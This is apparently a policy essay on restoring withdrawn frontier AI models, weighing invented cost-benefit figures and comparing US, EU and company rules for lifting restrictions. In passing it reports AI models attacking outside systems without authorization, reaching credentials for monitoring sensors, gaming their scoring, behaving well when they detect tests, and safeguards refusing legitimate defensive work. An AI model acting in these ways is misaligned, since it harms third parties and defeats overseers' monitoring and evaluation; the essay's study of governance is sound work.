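Suppose cyberattacks cost $400 million a week, and a developer could restore access to a withdrawn model for vetted defenders only or for everyone. All figures here are invented.

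| Who gets the model | Harm averted per week | Added weekly chance of a $20 billion disaster | Expected cost of that chance | Net benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | $100 million | 0.1% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Everyone | $120 million | 2% | $400 million | −$280 million |

Vetted defenders provide most of the benefit because they look after the most widely used software and networks, while most of the danger comes from other users. Opening the model to the public as well would add $20 million of benefit and $380 million of expected harm a week. If officials considered only a full return or none, they would keep the model off and lose the $80 million a week they could gain by restoring it only for vetted defenders.

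Now suppose that defenders already have a substitute that averts $80 million in damage a week. The withdrawn model would avert only $20 million more, which equals the expected cost of the risk, so a restricted return would break even. Defenders need the model less because they have the substitute, even though the attacks are as costly and the model is as good as before.

The example assumes that vetting users makes a disaster 20 times less likely. That is plausible if the danger is misuse, since most vetted defenders don't want to attack anyone. It is less plausible if the danger is that the model itself misbehaves. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that government testers were using Mythos 5 when it attacked a real software project in July 2026. The risk from that kind of fault depends more on how much people use the model and what it can reach than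 on what they intend. A return restricted to vetted users would then also need strong containment.

### Is it worth waiting for a test?

The 0.1% weekly risk could be an average of two possibilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the repair worked and the restored model adds no risk, and a 20% chance that it failed and the model carries a 0.5% weekly chance of disaster, an expected loss of $100 million a week. Suppose also that the emergency will last ten weeks and that one week of testing would show whether the repair worked.

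Without a substitute, the two choices for vetted defenders compare as follows:

- **Return at once:** 10 weeks × $80 million = $800 million.
- **Wait a week:** 80% × 9 weeks × $100 million = $720 million. If the test shows that the repair failed, the model stays off.

In this example, restoring the model immediately is better than testing it for a week first, even with a one in five chance that the repair failed. If the repair did fail, the model would still avert $100 million in harm a week, which equals its expected cost. Finding out that the repair failed would therefore save nothing, and the test would delay the model's protection by a week.

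With the substitute, waiting becomes the better choice. A working repair now gains $20 million a week, while a failed one loses $80 million. Restoring the model at once yields nothing on average, but waiting for the test result yields 80% × 9 × $20 million = $144 million. The substitute makes waiting cheaper and makes a failed repair worse than leaving the model off, so the test result could now change the decision.

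Real tests are rarely conclusive within a week. If a test catches only some of the failed repairs but never rejects a good one, the value of waiting is proportional to the share of failures it catches. A test that catches half of them is still worth $72 million. If the model detects the test and behaves well during it, the test might catch almost none, and waiting for it would gain very little.

The developer could also restore the model to defenders immediately, test it during the first week and withdraw it again if it fails. On these numbers, this matches the better option in both cases, yielding $800 million without the substitute and $144 million with it. It works only if the developer really would withdraw the model again. By then, defenders may have built their response around the model, and the developer may argue, as the maker of Elevidys did at first, that the danger doesn't apply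 to most users.

### The people at risk have not agreed to it

A patient with multiple sclerosis can decide that the benefits of natalizumab are worth the risk of a brain infection, but nobody asks a hospital's patients whether they accept the risk that someone will use a restored model to steal their records. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the break-in.

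One response is to count harm to such people more heavily. In the invented case without a substitute, a restricted return would still be worthwhile unless officials gave that harm more than five times its ordinary weight. With the substitute, a restricted return only breaks even, so any extra weight would make it a net loss. A general return is a net loss even without extra weight.

There are three arguments for the extra weight. Patients on alosetron could watch for early symptoms and stop taking the drug, but outsiders can't protect themselves this way because they may not know that the model is involved. The developer and its customers are also likely to underestimate the risk, because they get much of the benefit while others would suffer in a disaster. And on many moral views, causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If a developer restores a dangerous model and someone uses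 it to shut down a power grid, the developer shares responsibility in a way that it does not for attacks made with other tools.

The main argument against giving extra weight to harm from the restored model is that victims of the attacks already under way haven't agreed to their risk either. If officials counted harm from the model double, they would accept up to $2 of harm from attackers to avoid $1 of harm from the model. Often the same people would bear both risks. People abroad also had no say in the US order that took the models away. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, argued in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that blocking allies from the best defensive tools could hurt the United States too, because an attacker can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad.

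When restoring the model and keeping it off would both endanger people who agreed to neither, it seems fairest to count the harm from each equally and to deal with the developer's bias separately, by distrusting its estimate of the risk. Consent matters much more when the benefit of restoring the model is convenience for customers or revenue for the company, because people who never agreed to the new risk would bear it and get little protection in return.

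### Did defenders need Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The clearest public claim that the models were needed came in June 2026, while both were off. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter urging the US government to lift its restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

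The letter's signatories complained that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders". But SC Media reported that they also described Anthropic's Mythos-class models as "quite good" and "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Like Anthropic, they argued that weaker models could do much the same. If that is true, the withdrawal had little purpose, but defenders also lost little by it. Zack Korman, a cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also noted that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway, because Project Glasswing was so exclusive.

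The two claims are partly compatible. The government was alarmed by the ability to write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw is real, but many models could do that. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn such code into fully autonomous attacks. Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) for security bugs. If Stamos was right, defenders had a better case for restoring Mythos 5 than for restoring Fable 5. Mythos 5 was also more dangerous, which fits the government's decision to restore it only to selected organizations at first.

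Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful for defense. The extra false alarms after Fable 5's return partly supported her argument. The comparison should therefore use the harm that the repaired model would prevent, which may be less than the original prevented. The loss of usefulness may be temporary, though. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

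### Would a weaker model have done the job?

Some of the best evidence that Mythos models help defenders comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla then fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. The weaker Opus 4.6 had earlier helped it find 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, also tested Mythos on its live code and found that the model could chain minor bugs together and check whether attackers could exploit them.

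Mythos Preview found 12 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, but this was not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla had probably become better at using them in the meantime. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" with part of the work. At least some of the difference is probably real, because the paper describes a sudden improvement in AI bug reports, which had mostly been a nuisance a few months earlier.

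Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reaches a less favorable conclusion. Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, and they recovered much of the same analysis. But Fort had already isolated the relevant code, and finding it in a large program is a big part of the job. Fort's company also sells a competing system. The study does support the narrower point that good software and expertise around a weaker model can replace some of a stronger model's skill, though defenders would need to have built that software before the emergency.

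A better test would give two equally skilled teams the same code and the same time, with one team using the withdrawn model and the other using the best available substitute. Neither comparison did this. Even if the team with the withdrawn model found clearly more flaws, that would not show how much harm the model prevents, because attackers might never have found or used some of those flaws.

Hugging Face's response to its break-in is one of the few well-documented cases of defenders managing with a substitute. Its team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept stolen credentials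 and attack data inside the company. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work, but the case covers only one kind of defense, and nobody knows whether a stronger model would have done better.

Those commercial models were available to the public throughout, so lack of access wasn't the problem. A model restored to everyone usually needs strict filters, which may block the work that an emergency requires. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate defensive work, and planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. General access may therefore add even less protection than one would expect from the number of new users, unless the developer also loosens the filters and accepts more misuse.

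### What defenders needed during the autumn attacks

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They found familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected API, faster than before. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

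For most of these victims, ordinary security work was the best substitute for an advanced model. An organization that has neglected this work for years can't catch up in a week, so AI could still help by finding the worst gaps quickly. But a cheap model would often be enough, since the attackers were using cheap models to find the same gaps. Illegal resale is also a reason to be careful about restoring general access, because more accounts create more opportunities for resale.

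Defenders also can't use a model's full abilities as freely as attackers can. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said that attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it fails, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each defensive action. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that organizations could not yet rely on AI agents for defense. If approving fixes takes longer than finding flaws, a better model will avert less harm than its skill suggests. This applies less to work like Mozilla's, where engineers could test a fix before releasing it.

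Fable 5 had been back for two months by September, so the autumn attacks don't show what harm its absence would have done. The June shutdown provides only a little evidence. Martin reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Losing both models for two or three weeks evidently didn't set off an immediate wave of attacks, but many months later, attackers could still exploit a flaw that went unfixed in June.

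OpenAI, which sells the tools it wants defenders to adopt, makes a broader argument for speed in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* and *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It argues that defenders have a limited time to fix old weaknesses before attackers widely have advanced AI. This is a good reason to start early, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. But defenders can also use the models still in service, so the argument doesn't show that they need a particular withdrawn one.

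A withdrawn model becomes easier to replace as other models improve. In December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although AISI had not planted a way in. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. The result suggests that defenders who need a model expert at finding flaws now have more alternatives to Mythos 5 than they had in June, provided they can get access. It also shows how much harm such a model could do if the public could use it without safeguards.

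### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody knows whether the weekly chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, and measuring it would take too long. By the rule used for clean test runs, we would need 3,000 weeks without a disaster, or about 58 years, to show with 95% confidence that the weekly chance is below 0.1%.

Officials can instead check whether the decision changes when the guess does. This table makes both chances of disaster in the invented case five times lower, then five times higher:

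| Weekly chance of disaster (vetted defenders / everyone) | Vetted defenders, no substitute | Vetted defenders, with substitute | Everyone, no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% / 0.4% | $96 million | $16 million | $40 million |
| 0.1% / 2% | $80 million | $0 | −$280 million |
| 0.5% / 10% | $0 | −$80 million | −$1,880 million |

A restricted return beats a general one in every row. Changing the benefits doesn't easily reverse this. Even if general access prevented all $400 million of weekly losses from attacks, it would only break even at a 2% chance of disaster, while a restricted return would still gain $80 million. General access would be the better choice only if it added less than about 0.1 percentage points to the weekly risk, compared with 1.9 in the original example. This could happen with a model no more dangerous than those already on sale.

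Without a substitute, restoring the model to vetted defenders at least breaks even in every case in the table. With the substitute, restoring it can gain $16 million a week or lose $80 million, so the calculation can't show whether to restore it. A week of testing is most useful in this situation, because the right decision is unclear and waiting costs little.

Officials only need to agree on whether the probability of a disaster is above or below the break-even point, not on its exact value. The break-even point is the harm the model would avert beyond what the substitute would, divided by the harm a disaster would cause. For vetted defenders, it is 0.5% a week without the substitute and 0.1% with it. Two experts who estimate the probability at 0.05% and 0.3% a week could therefore agree to restore the model if defenders had nothing else, but they would disagree if defenders had a good substitute.

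The cost of a disaster is also uncertain, and the worst cases, though rare, add a lot to the average. If one disaster in a hundred cost $2 trillion instead of $20 billion, the average cost would roughly double. Restoring the model with restrictions would then still gain about $60 million a week if it had no substitute, but would lose about $20 million a week if it had one. If officials can't put a credible limit on the damage, this calculation can't justify restoring the model.

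The value of a substitute is much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. Within days, defenders can test other models on their own systems, without restoring the withdrawn one, and see which urgent tasks they still can't do. A developer or government that claims an emergency requires the model's return should be able to name those tasks.

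## Who should have the power to restore a model?

Before a withdrawn model can be restored, someone has to decide which estimates of harm to believe and how much risk to accept. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department made that decision for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI made it alone for its long-running model. Neither followed a legal procedure for restoring a model, because US law doesn't have one. Very few AI rules cover how to lift a restriction, although most cover how to impose one.

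### European rules on lifting a restriction

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. National authorities oversee AI systems, while the European Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into their products. If a company fails to correct a risky system in time, the national authority can provisionally restrict or ban it, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* explains.

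Future of Life Institute's *Article 82* reproduces a rule on high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or essential services. If a system meets every requirement of the EU AI Act but still presents a risk, the authority can require the company to remove that risk, so compliance alone would not be enough to get a withdrawn system back. The rule has applied since August 2026, but there is little to apply it to yet because lawmakers postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

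Two EU rules deal with lifting a national restriction. Under Article 81, a country must withdraw a measure that the Commission finds unjustified. If an authority imposes an urgent measure before hearing the company, general product rules also require it to review that measure promptly. Both rules mainly help companies that should never have faced the measure, and offer much less to a company whose system was dangerous but has since been repaired.

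Under the current text of the AI Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the company can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behavior.

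This procedure is meant to avoid a withdrawal, but it could easily be adapted to end one. It would improve on what happened in June 2026, when the public learned of some of Anthropic's promises through press reports of a letter from the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce those promises.

In July 2026, the European Commission added procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the company broke the law. The regulation sets no end date for such an order and no test for lifting it. It does allow the Commission to reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. A decision to restore a model should be open to reversal for the same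 reasons.

### US rules and the complaints about them

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order assigns security tasks to five officials, including the secretaries of homeland security and the Treasury, but puts none of them in charge. The directive to withdraw the model in June came from the Commerce Department rather than any of the five, and the department had still not published it by October.

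The department's approval was not much clearer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a public statement, reported by Axios, that the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", which is a policy goal rather than a finding that the model was safe. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and other developers could not tell from the decision what they would have to do in the same position.

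Anthropic and OpenAI both complained about the lack of a predictable process. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also asked, when it announced that Fable 5 would return, for rules that would apply equally to all leading developers and give cyber defenders certainty about their access. OpenAI, which had just limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The complaint is fair, even though predictable approvals also suit the companies, because defenders can't plan their work around a model if nobody knows what would get it restored.

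Later US measures have not filled the gap. On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends audits but contains nothing about halting a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents but do not give anyone the power to stop a model or approve its return.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would go furthest. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days and then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. Even this bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming use.

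### A survey of forty sets of rules

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, examines forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop AI, which could mean stopping a running system, a service, sales of a product or further development. Only three of those seven cover a system already in operation. None of the forty gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve and when use may resume.

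The count makes the law look somewhat weaker than it is. Thirteen of the 40 are state laws about companion chatbots, none of which has a stopping requirement. Without them, the figure is seven out of 27. Perez also acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete. But the finding about resuming use doesn't depend on these proportions, since even the strongest rules on the list contain little about it.

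Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that someone or something stopped the system in only 241 of them. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cutoffs stopped the system in 32. These figures are approximate because two AI models classified the incidents. Perez checked 24 cases where the models had agreed and changed the answer in five. The figures suggest that companies and agencies have the most practice at stopping AI. Perez did not record who later allowed the systems back.

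Perez wants governments to have emergency power over developers and over the companies that host models and carry their requests. Each order would state its reasons, set conditions for resuming use and name who may certify that the developer has met them. It would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could get a prompt review.

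The most debatable part is letting a withdrawal expire if officials miss a deadline. This would prevent them from keeping a model off indefinitely out of caution or spite, but a dangerous model could return without anyone deciding it was safe. It would be better to require officials to publish a decision by the deadline and to keep the model off until they do. If they failed to decide, the developer could ask a court to order them to.

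### What company policies allow

*The Law of Stop* reports that none of the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers halting a model that is already running. Google DeepMind's policy is to not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's policy is to stop developing a model that reaches its "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Because the companies have no rule for withdrawing a model, they have no separate rule for restoring one, and would presumably treat a restoration like any other release.

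At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep the final decision inside the company. Outsiders may test a model or criticize the evidence, but the developer doesn't need their agreement. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable, but they judge for themselves whether that has happened.

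Competition can also lower the standard. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic describes three situations involving competitors in its policy, and promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of them. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 policy that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

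The argument for these exceptions is that keeping one model off achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. That can be true if the model was withdrawn because of a jailbreak that reveals nothing new. But it is a poor reason to restore a model that attacks other companies' systems on its own, because each such model adds to the harm. The exceptions could also weaken safeguards over time, as each company cites the last one that relaxed its own.

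### Letting the developer decide

A developer knows the most about its model and can act faster than anyone else. It has the weights, the training records and the engineers who made the repair, and it can withdraw the model again within minutes if the return goes badly. Requiring outside permission could discourage early withdrawals, since a company that can't easily bring a model back has more reason to leave it running despite safety concerns.

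The developer also has the most to gain from restoring the model. Even an honest team can trust its own fix too much, as OpenAI did in July when its agents got online again within days of a repair. A developer that decides alone can stop and restart work without outsiders knowing. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose two delays until August 2026: a February rollback in training Mythos Preview, after the model had learned to game its scoring, and an April freeze on some training environments.

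The developer's expertise may also become less independent of its models. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and also be good at hiding evidence. A company deciding whether to restore a model could then be relying partly on analysis by that model or a closely related one.

Letting the developer decide alone works best when the fault is minor or the model is used only inside the company. It is also fairly safe from political misuse, provided the government can't pressure the company in other ways. The developer's approval alone is not enough for a public model that could cause a disaster for people who never agreed to the risk.

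### Letting a government agency decide

A government agency can weigh harm to everyone, including people who are not the developer's customers. It may also have information the company doesn't, such as secret intelligence about a coming attack. In a democracy, voters and legislators can hold officials to account for how much risk they accept. The FAA already makes such decisions for aircraft under a standing law.

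Officials can also act quickly, as Commerce did in June. Expertise is a bigger problem than speed. Commerce had its own testers at CAISI, but few governments have enough specialists to examine a new model without the developer's help. In South Korea, the head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, so it might be unclear who should approve the model's return.

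The strongest objection to giving the government this power is political misuse. A government could keep a disfavored company's model withdrawn for longer, or approve a favored company's model on weak evidence. It could also have a financial interest in the decision. The Center for AI Safety noted that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the US government a 5% stake as part of a proposal for other AI developers to do the same. If that happened, the government would be deciding whether to restore models made by companies it partly owned.

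A government might also restore a model for its own use. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is useful to spies and armed forces, as well as to people defending hospitals and power grids. The National Security Agency, which protects US networks and spies on foreign ones, was reportedly going to help set the standards for approving models. An agency that wants to use a model has a conflict of interest much like the company's, and it can keep its reasons secret. There is no public evidence that the government approved Mythos 5 in June so that it could use it for spying.

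The law provides limited protection against a government restoring a withdrawn model for its own use. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize national defense orders, and a government might try to use it to demand access to a withdrawn model. A government can be justified in using such a model, for example to protect its networks during an attack. But that use should require the same evidence as any other restricted return, even if reviewers must see the evidence in secret. The developer should also be able to refuse, because its engineers may know of a danger that officials would prefer to ignore.

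### Requiring an independent body to agree

An independent technical body would judge the repair without a stake in the company's revenue or the government's plans. It could see evidence from several developers, so it might notice that a repair had failed elsewhere. The EU has already created some of the powers such a body would need. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have, including to the weights, and tell the developer not to log what the testers do.

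The Commission can also appoint outside experts. It checks whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It can keep a list of approved experts and choose from it without a new selection process, which would save time in an emergency. The experts only advise the Commission and can't block a model's return.

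Other arrangements for outside evaluation are weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, with employee-level access and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do this, but the evaluators' rights would depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate. Connecticut plans to approve up to five organizations to verify AI models in a pilot program from 2027 to 2030. Developers can choose not to take part, and the state can't use the results in its own enforcement cases.

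The main objection to giving independent evaluators a veto over restoring a model is that they would probably be too cautious. Everyone would know if a model they approved caused a disaster, but few people would blame them if attackers broke into a hospital that a withdrawn model could have helped protect. Their independence would also be hard to maintain, because the field is small and many experts have worked for a developer or hope to. The veto would also make them an attractive target for lobbying.

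A narrower veto would avoid some of these problems. The body would decide only whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, for example that a repair blocks new versions of an attack or that monitoring catches most failures. Officials who can be voted out or dismissed should decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking during a war or a wave of cyberattacks, since technical experts have no special authority on that question.

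### Appealing to a court or panel

Courts are well suited to checking whether officials followed the law, treated companies equally and gave real reasons. They are also harder for a government to pressure than its own agencies are. A company that believes officials are punishing it needs to be able to appeal to someone else.

The US ban on deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows that challengers can quickly win a court order against a ban and still gain little from it. The government imposed a six-month ban, and within about a month a federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", objecting that the government had treated every deepwater rig as being as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed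 that finding in 2013 because the original ruling had covered only the first ban.

A court can issue an emergency ruling in days or weeks, but a full case can take years. The dispute over whether the data company hiQ could collect information from LinkedIn took more than five years to reach a final judgment. Judges also can't easily check technical claims. When US regulators ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete models built with improperly obtained data, they relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. A court asked to restore an AI model would likewise have to rely on tests run by others.

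A specialist appeal panel with judges and engineers could be faster and better informed. It should send a bad decision back to the agency with a short deadline, rather than decide for itself whether to release the model, so that the agency remains responsible. Both the developer and people harmed by the model should be able to appeal. Otherwise every appeal would seek the model's return, since only the developer would have the right and the money to bring one. The Commission already does this to a small extent. If a company that builds on a model complains about it, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing the case.

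### Dividing the decision

Each of the four has something the others lack, so it makes sense to give them different parts of the decision. For a model that could cause serious harm to the public:

- The **developer** proposes the return and supplies the evidence. It can always refuse to restore its own model.
- The **independent body** tests the repair and publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. If it finds that the evidence doesn't, the model stays off.
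- The **agency** decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and who may use the model.
- The **court or panel** reviews whether the agency followed the rules, at the request of the developer or of people the model has harmed.

The same process should apply whether the government or the developer withdrew the model. Otherwise, a company could avoid scrutiny by withdrawing a model shortly before officials acted. Developers should still handle less serious cases themselves, because companies would probably stop calling anything a withdrawal if every faulty update had to go through four institutions.

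Involving four institutions could also delay an urgent return. To save time, the independent body can test the repair while the agency checks whether defenders have a substitute. The agency could also approve a small group of users first, as Commerce did with Mythos 5, and decide on the general public later. Countries may still disagree, as US and European aviation regulators briefly did over the 737 MAX, and each would decide for its own users.

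### Protecting the decision from pressure

Published reasons can help officials resist pressure, as the FDA's written standard probably did over hydroxychloroquine. A minister who wants a model back must then argue that it now passes the test it failed, or that the test was wrong. Some details, such as a working jailbreak, can't be published. The Commission's rules for cases against AI companies partly solve this problem by letting named outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted file if they agree to keep it confidential. The company's own employees can't see it. A similar group could review secret evidence about restoring a model and confirm that the public reasons match it.

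Evaluators who disagree with the agency's decision should be able to attach a signed explanation, which the agency would have to publish and answer. This would make a weak case harder to hide and show later reviewers where to look if the model failed again.

Protection for dissenters inside companies is fairly narrow. California and Connecticut forbid AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, with quarterly reports to directors. An employee who thinks the tests for restoring a model are too weak might not be legally protected, because weak evidence isn't itself a specific danger. The law should cover that objection too.

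Deadlines protect companies from endless delay, but they can also put pressure on reviewers. The five-day limit in the AI Kill Switch Act is a reasonable example to follow because it requires an answer but doesn't restore the model automatically when time runs out. If the tests are unfinished, the agency should be able to answer "not yet", as long as it explains what is missing and sets a date for the next decision.

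Service contracts can create pressure to keep a model online even before the government is involved. A developer that promises customers 99.9% availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before it owes them compensation. Many contracts excuse interruptions caused by government orders. If they don't also excuse voluntary safety shutdowns, a developer that finds a dangerous fault does better financially by waiting for an order than by shutting the model down itself.

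The contract exceptions that O'Brien and colleagues recommend should therefore cover both kinds of shutdown. To stop companies from calling ordinary outages safety measures, the exceptions could apply only if the developer promptly reports the fault to the regulator. Customers would still bear some of the losses from the interruption. Government contracts need a similar clause, so that an agency can't use its position as a customer to demand a model that the government's own regulators have not approved.

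## What conditions should a withdrawn model meet before it returns?

However institutions divide the decision, they need a shared standard. Without one, the developer can't tell what evidence to collect, and the agency can't give a clear reason for refusing. Experience with drugs, aircraft and AI models suggests eight conditions:

1. The developer can explain the failure, or tests show that it can contain another one.
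2. People who did not make the repair have checked it, using tests that the repair team has not seen.
3. Particular users have an urgent task that no available substitute can do.
4. Only those users get the model, with only the tools and permissions that the task requires.
5. Someone monitors the model, and the developer has practiced withdrawing it again.
6. Before the model returns, the agency announces what would trigger a second withdrawal.
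7. Permission to use the model ends on a fixed date unless the agency renews it.
8. A named official makes the decision, answers for it and publishes the reasons.

A developer that can provide all the evidence expected of a new model should not have to prove that the withdrawn model is needed or restrict access to it, because new models don't usually face those two conditions. They matter when a model returns on less evidence, as in an emergency. The other six conditions should apply to any withdrawn model that could seriously harm the public.

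### Explaining the failure and checking the repair

The 737 MAX returned to service after its crashes had been explained, and the 787 returned with a tested way to contain battery fires. The Comet flew again with neither an explanation nor a tested safeguard. A good explanation of an AI model's failure should let the developer predict which situations will trigger it and which won't, so that testers can try both. Developers can often make such predictions for a jailbreak, but rarely for a model that acts without authorization.

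Containment is a weaker substitute for an explanation with an AI model than it was with the 787, because it can't limit harm outside the developer's computers, such as harm from a pathogen design that a user has already circulated. The agency should therefore accept containment without an explanation only when the developer controls the place where the damage would occur.

The alosetron dispute supports requiring an independent check, because the company estimated a far lower risk than FDA scientists did. AI testers have a harder job than the FDA had, because they often need the developer's help to run the model, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

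Testers also need several sets of new attacks in reserve. If a repaired model fails against one set, they have to tell the developer enough to fix the problem, and can't use that set as a fresh test afterward. This is a good reason to start writing the attacks as soon as a model is withdrawn.

### Proving the need and limiting access

The requirement to show that the model is needed comes from the FDA's emergency use authorization. The FDA can look up whether a drug has an approved alternative, but the best substitute for an AI model may change within weeks and depends on the skill of the people using it. Defenders therefore have to test the substitutes on the urgent task.

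Those deciding whether to restore a model should compare its substitutes with the repaired version that users would receive. Tom's Hardware reported that Fable 5 was among the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face analyze a break-in to its systems. Fable 5 had returned to the public earlier that month, but its return did not help with this task.

The drug natalizumab and the model Mythos 5 both returned to limited groups. The comparison with a drug is weaker for a model that is good at hacking, because someone who steals an approved user's password can use the model to harm people who never chose to use it. Checking users' identities is therefore not enough if their accounts are poorly protected.

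Limiting the number of users isn't enough either. Under the rules Srivastava proposes in R-BED, a limit such as 5% of customers reduces the scale of a failure but doesn't count as blocking the route to harm, because an attacker among the 5% would still get the whole model. If a model was withdrawn for attacking outside systems, cutting off its access to them would be a real restriction.

### Monitoring the model and withdrawing it again

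A restored model should have no way to reach the software that monitors it. The antibody pair bamlanivimab and etesevimab returned under a national system for tracking resistant variants, but an AI model, unlike a virus, might interfere with its monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for sensors in its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Axios did not report that the agents disabled the sensors.

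A rehearsal of a withdrawal has to include every company that offers the model. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service quickly. *The Law of Stop* cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5. But customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

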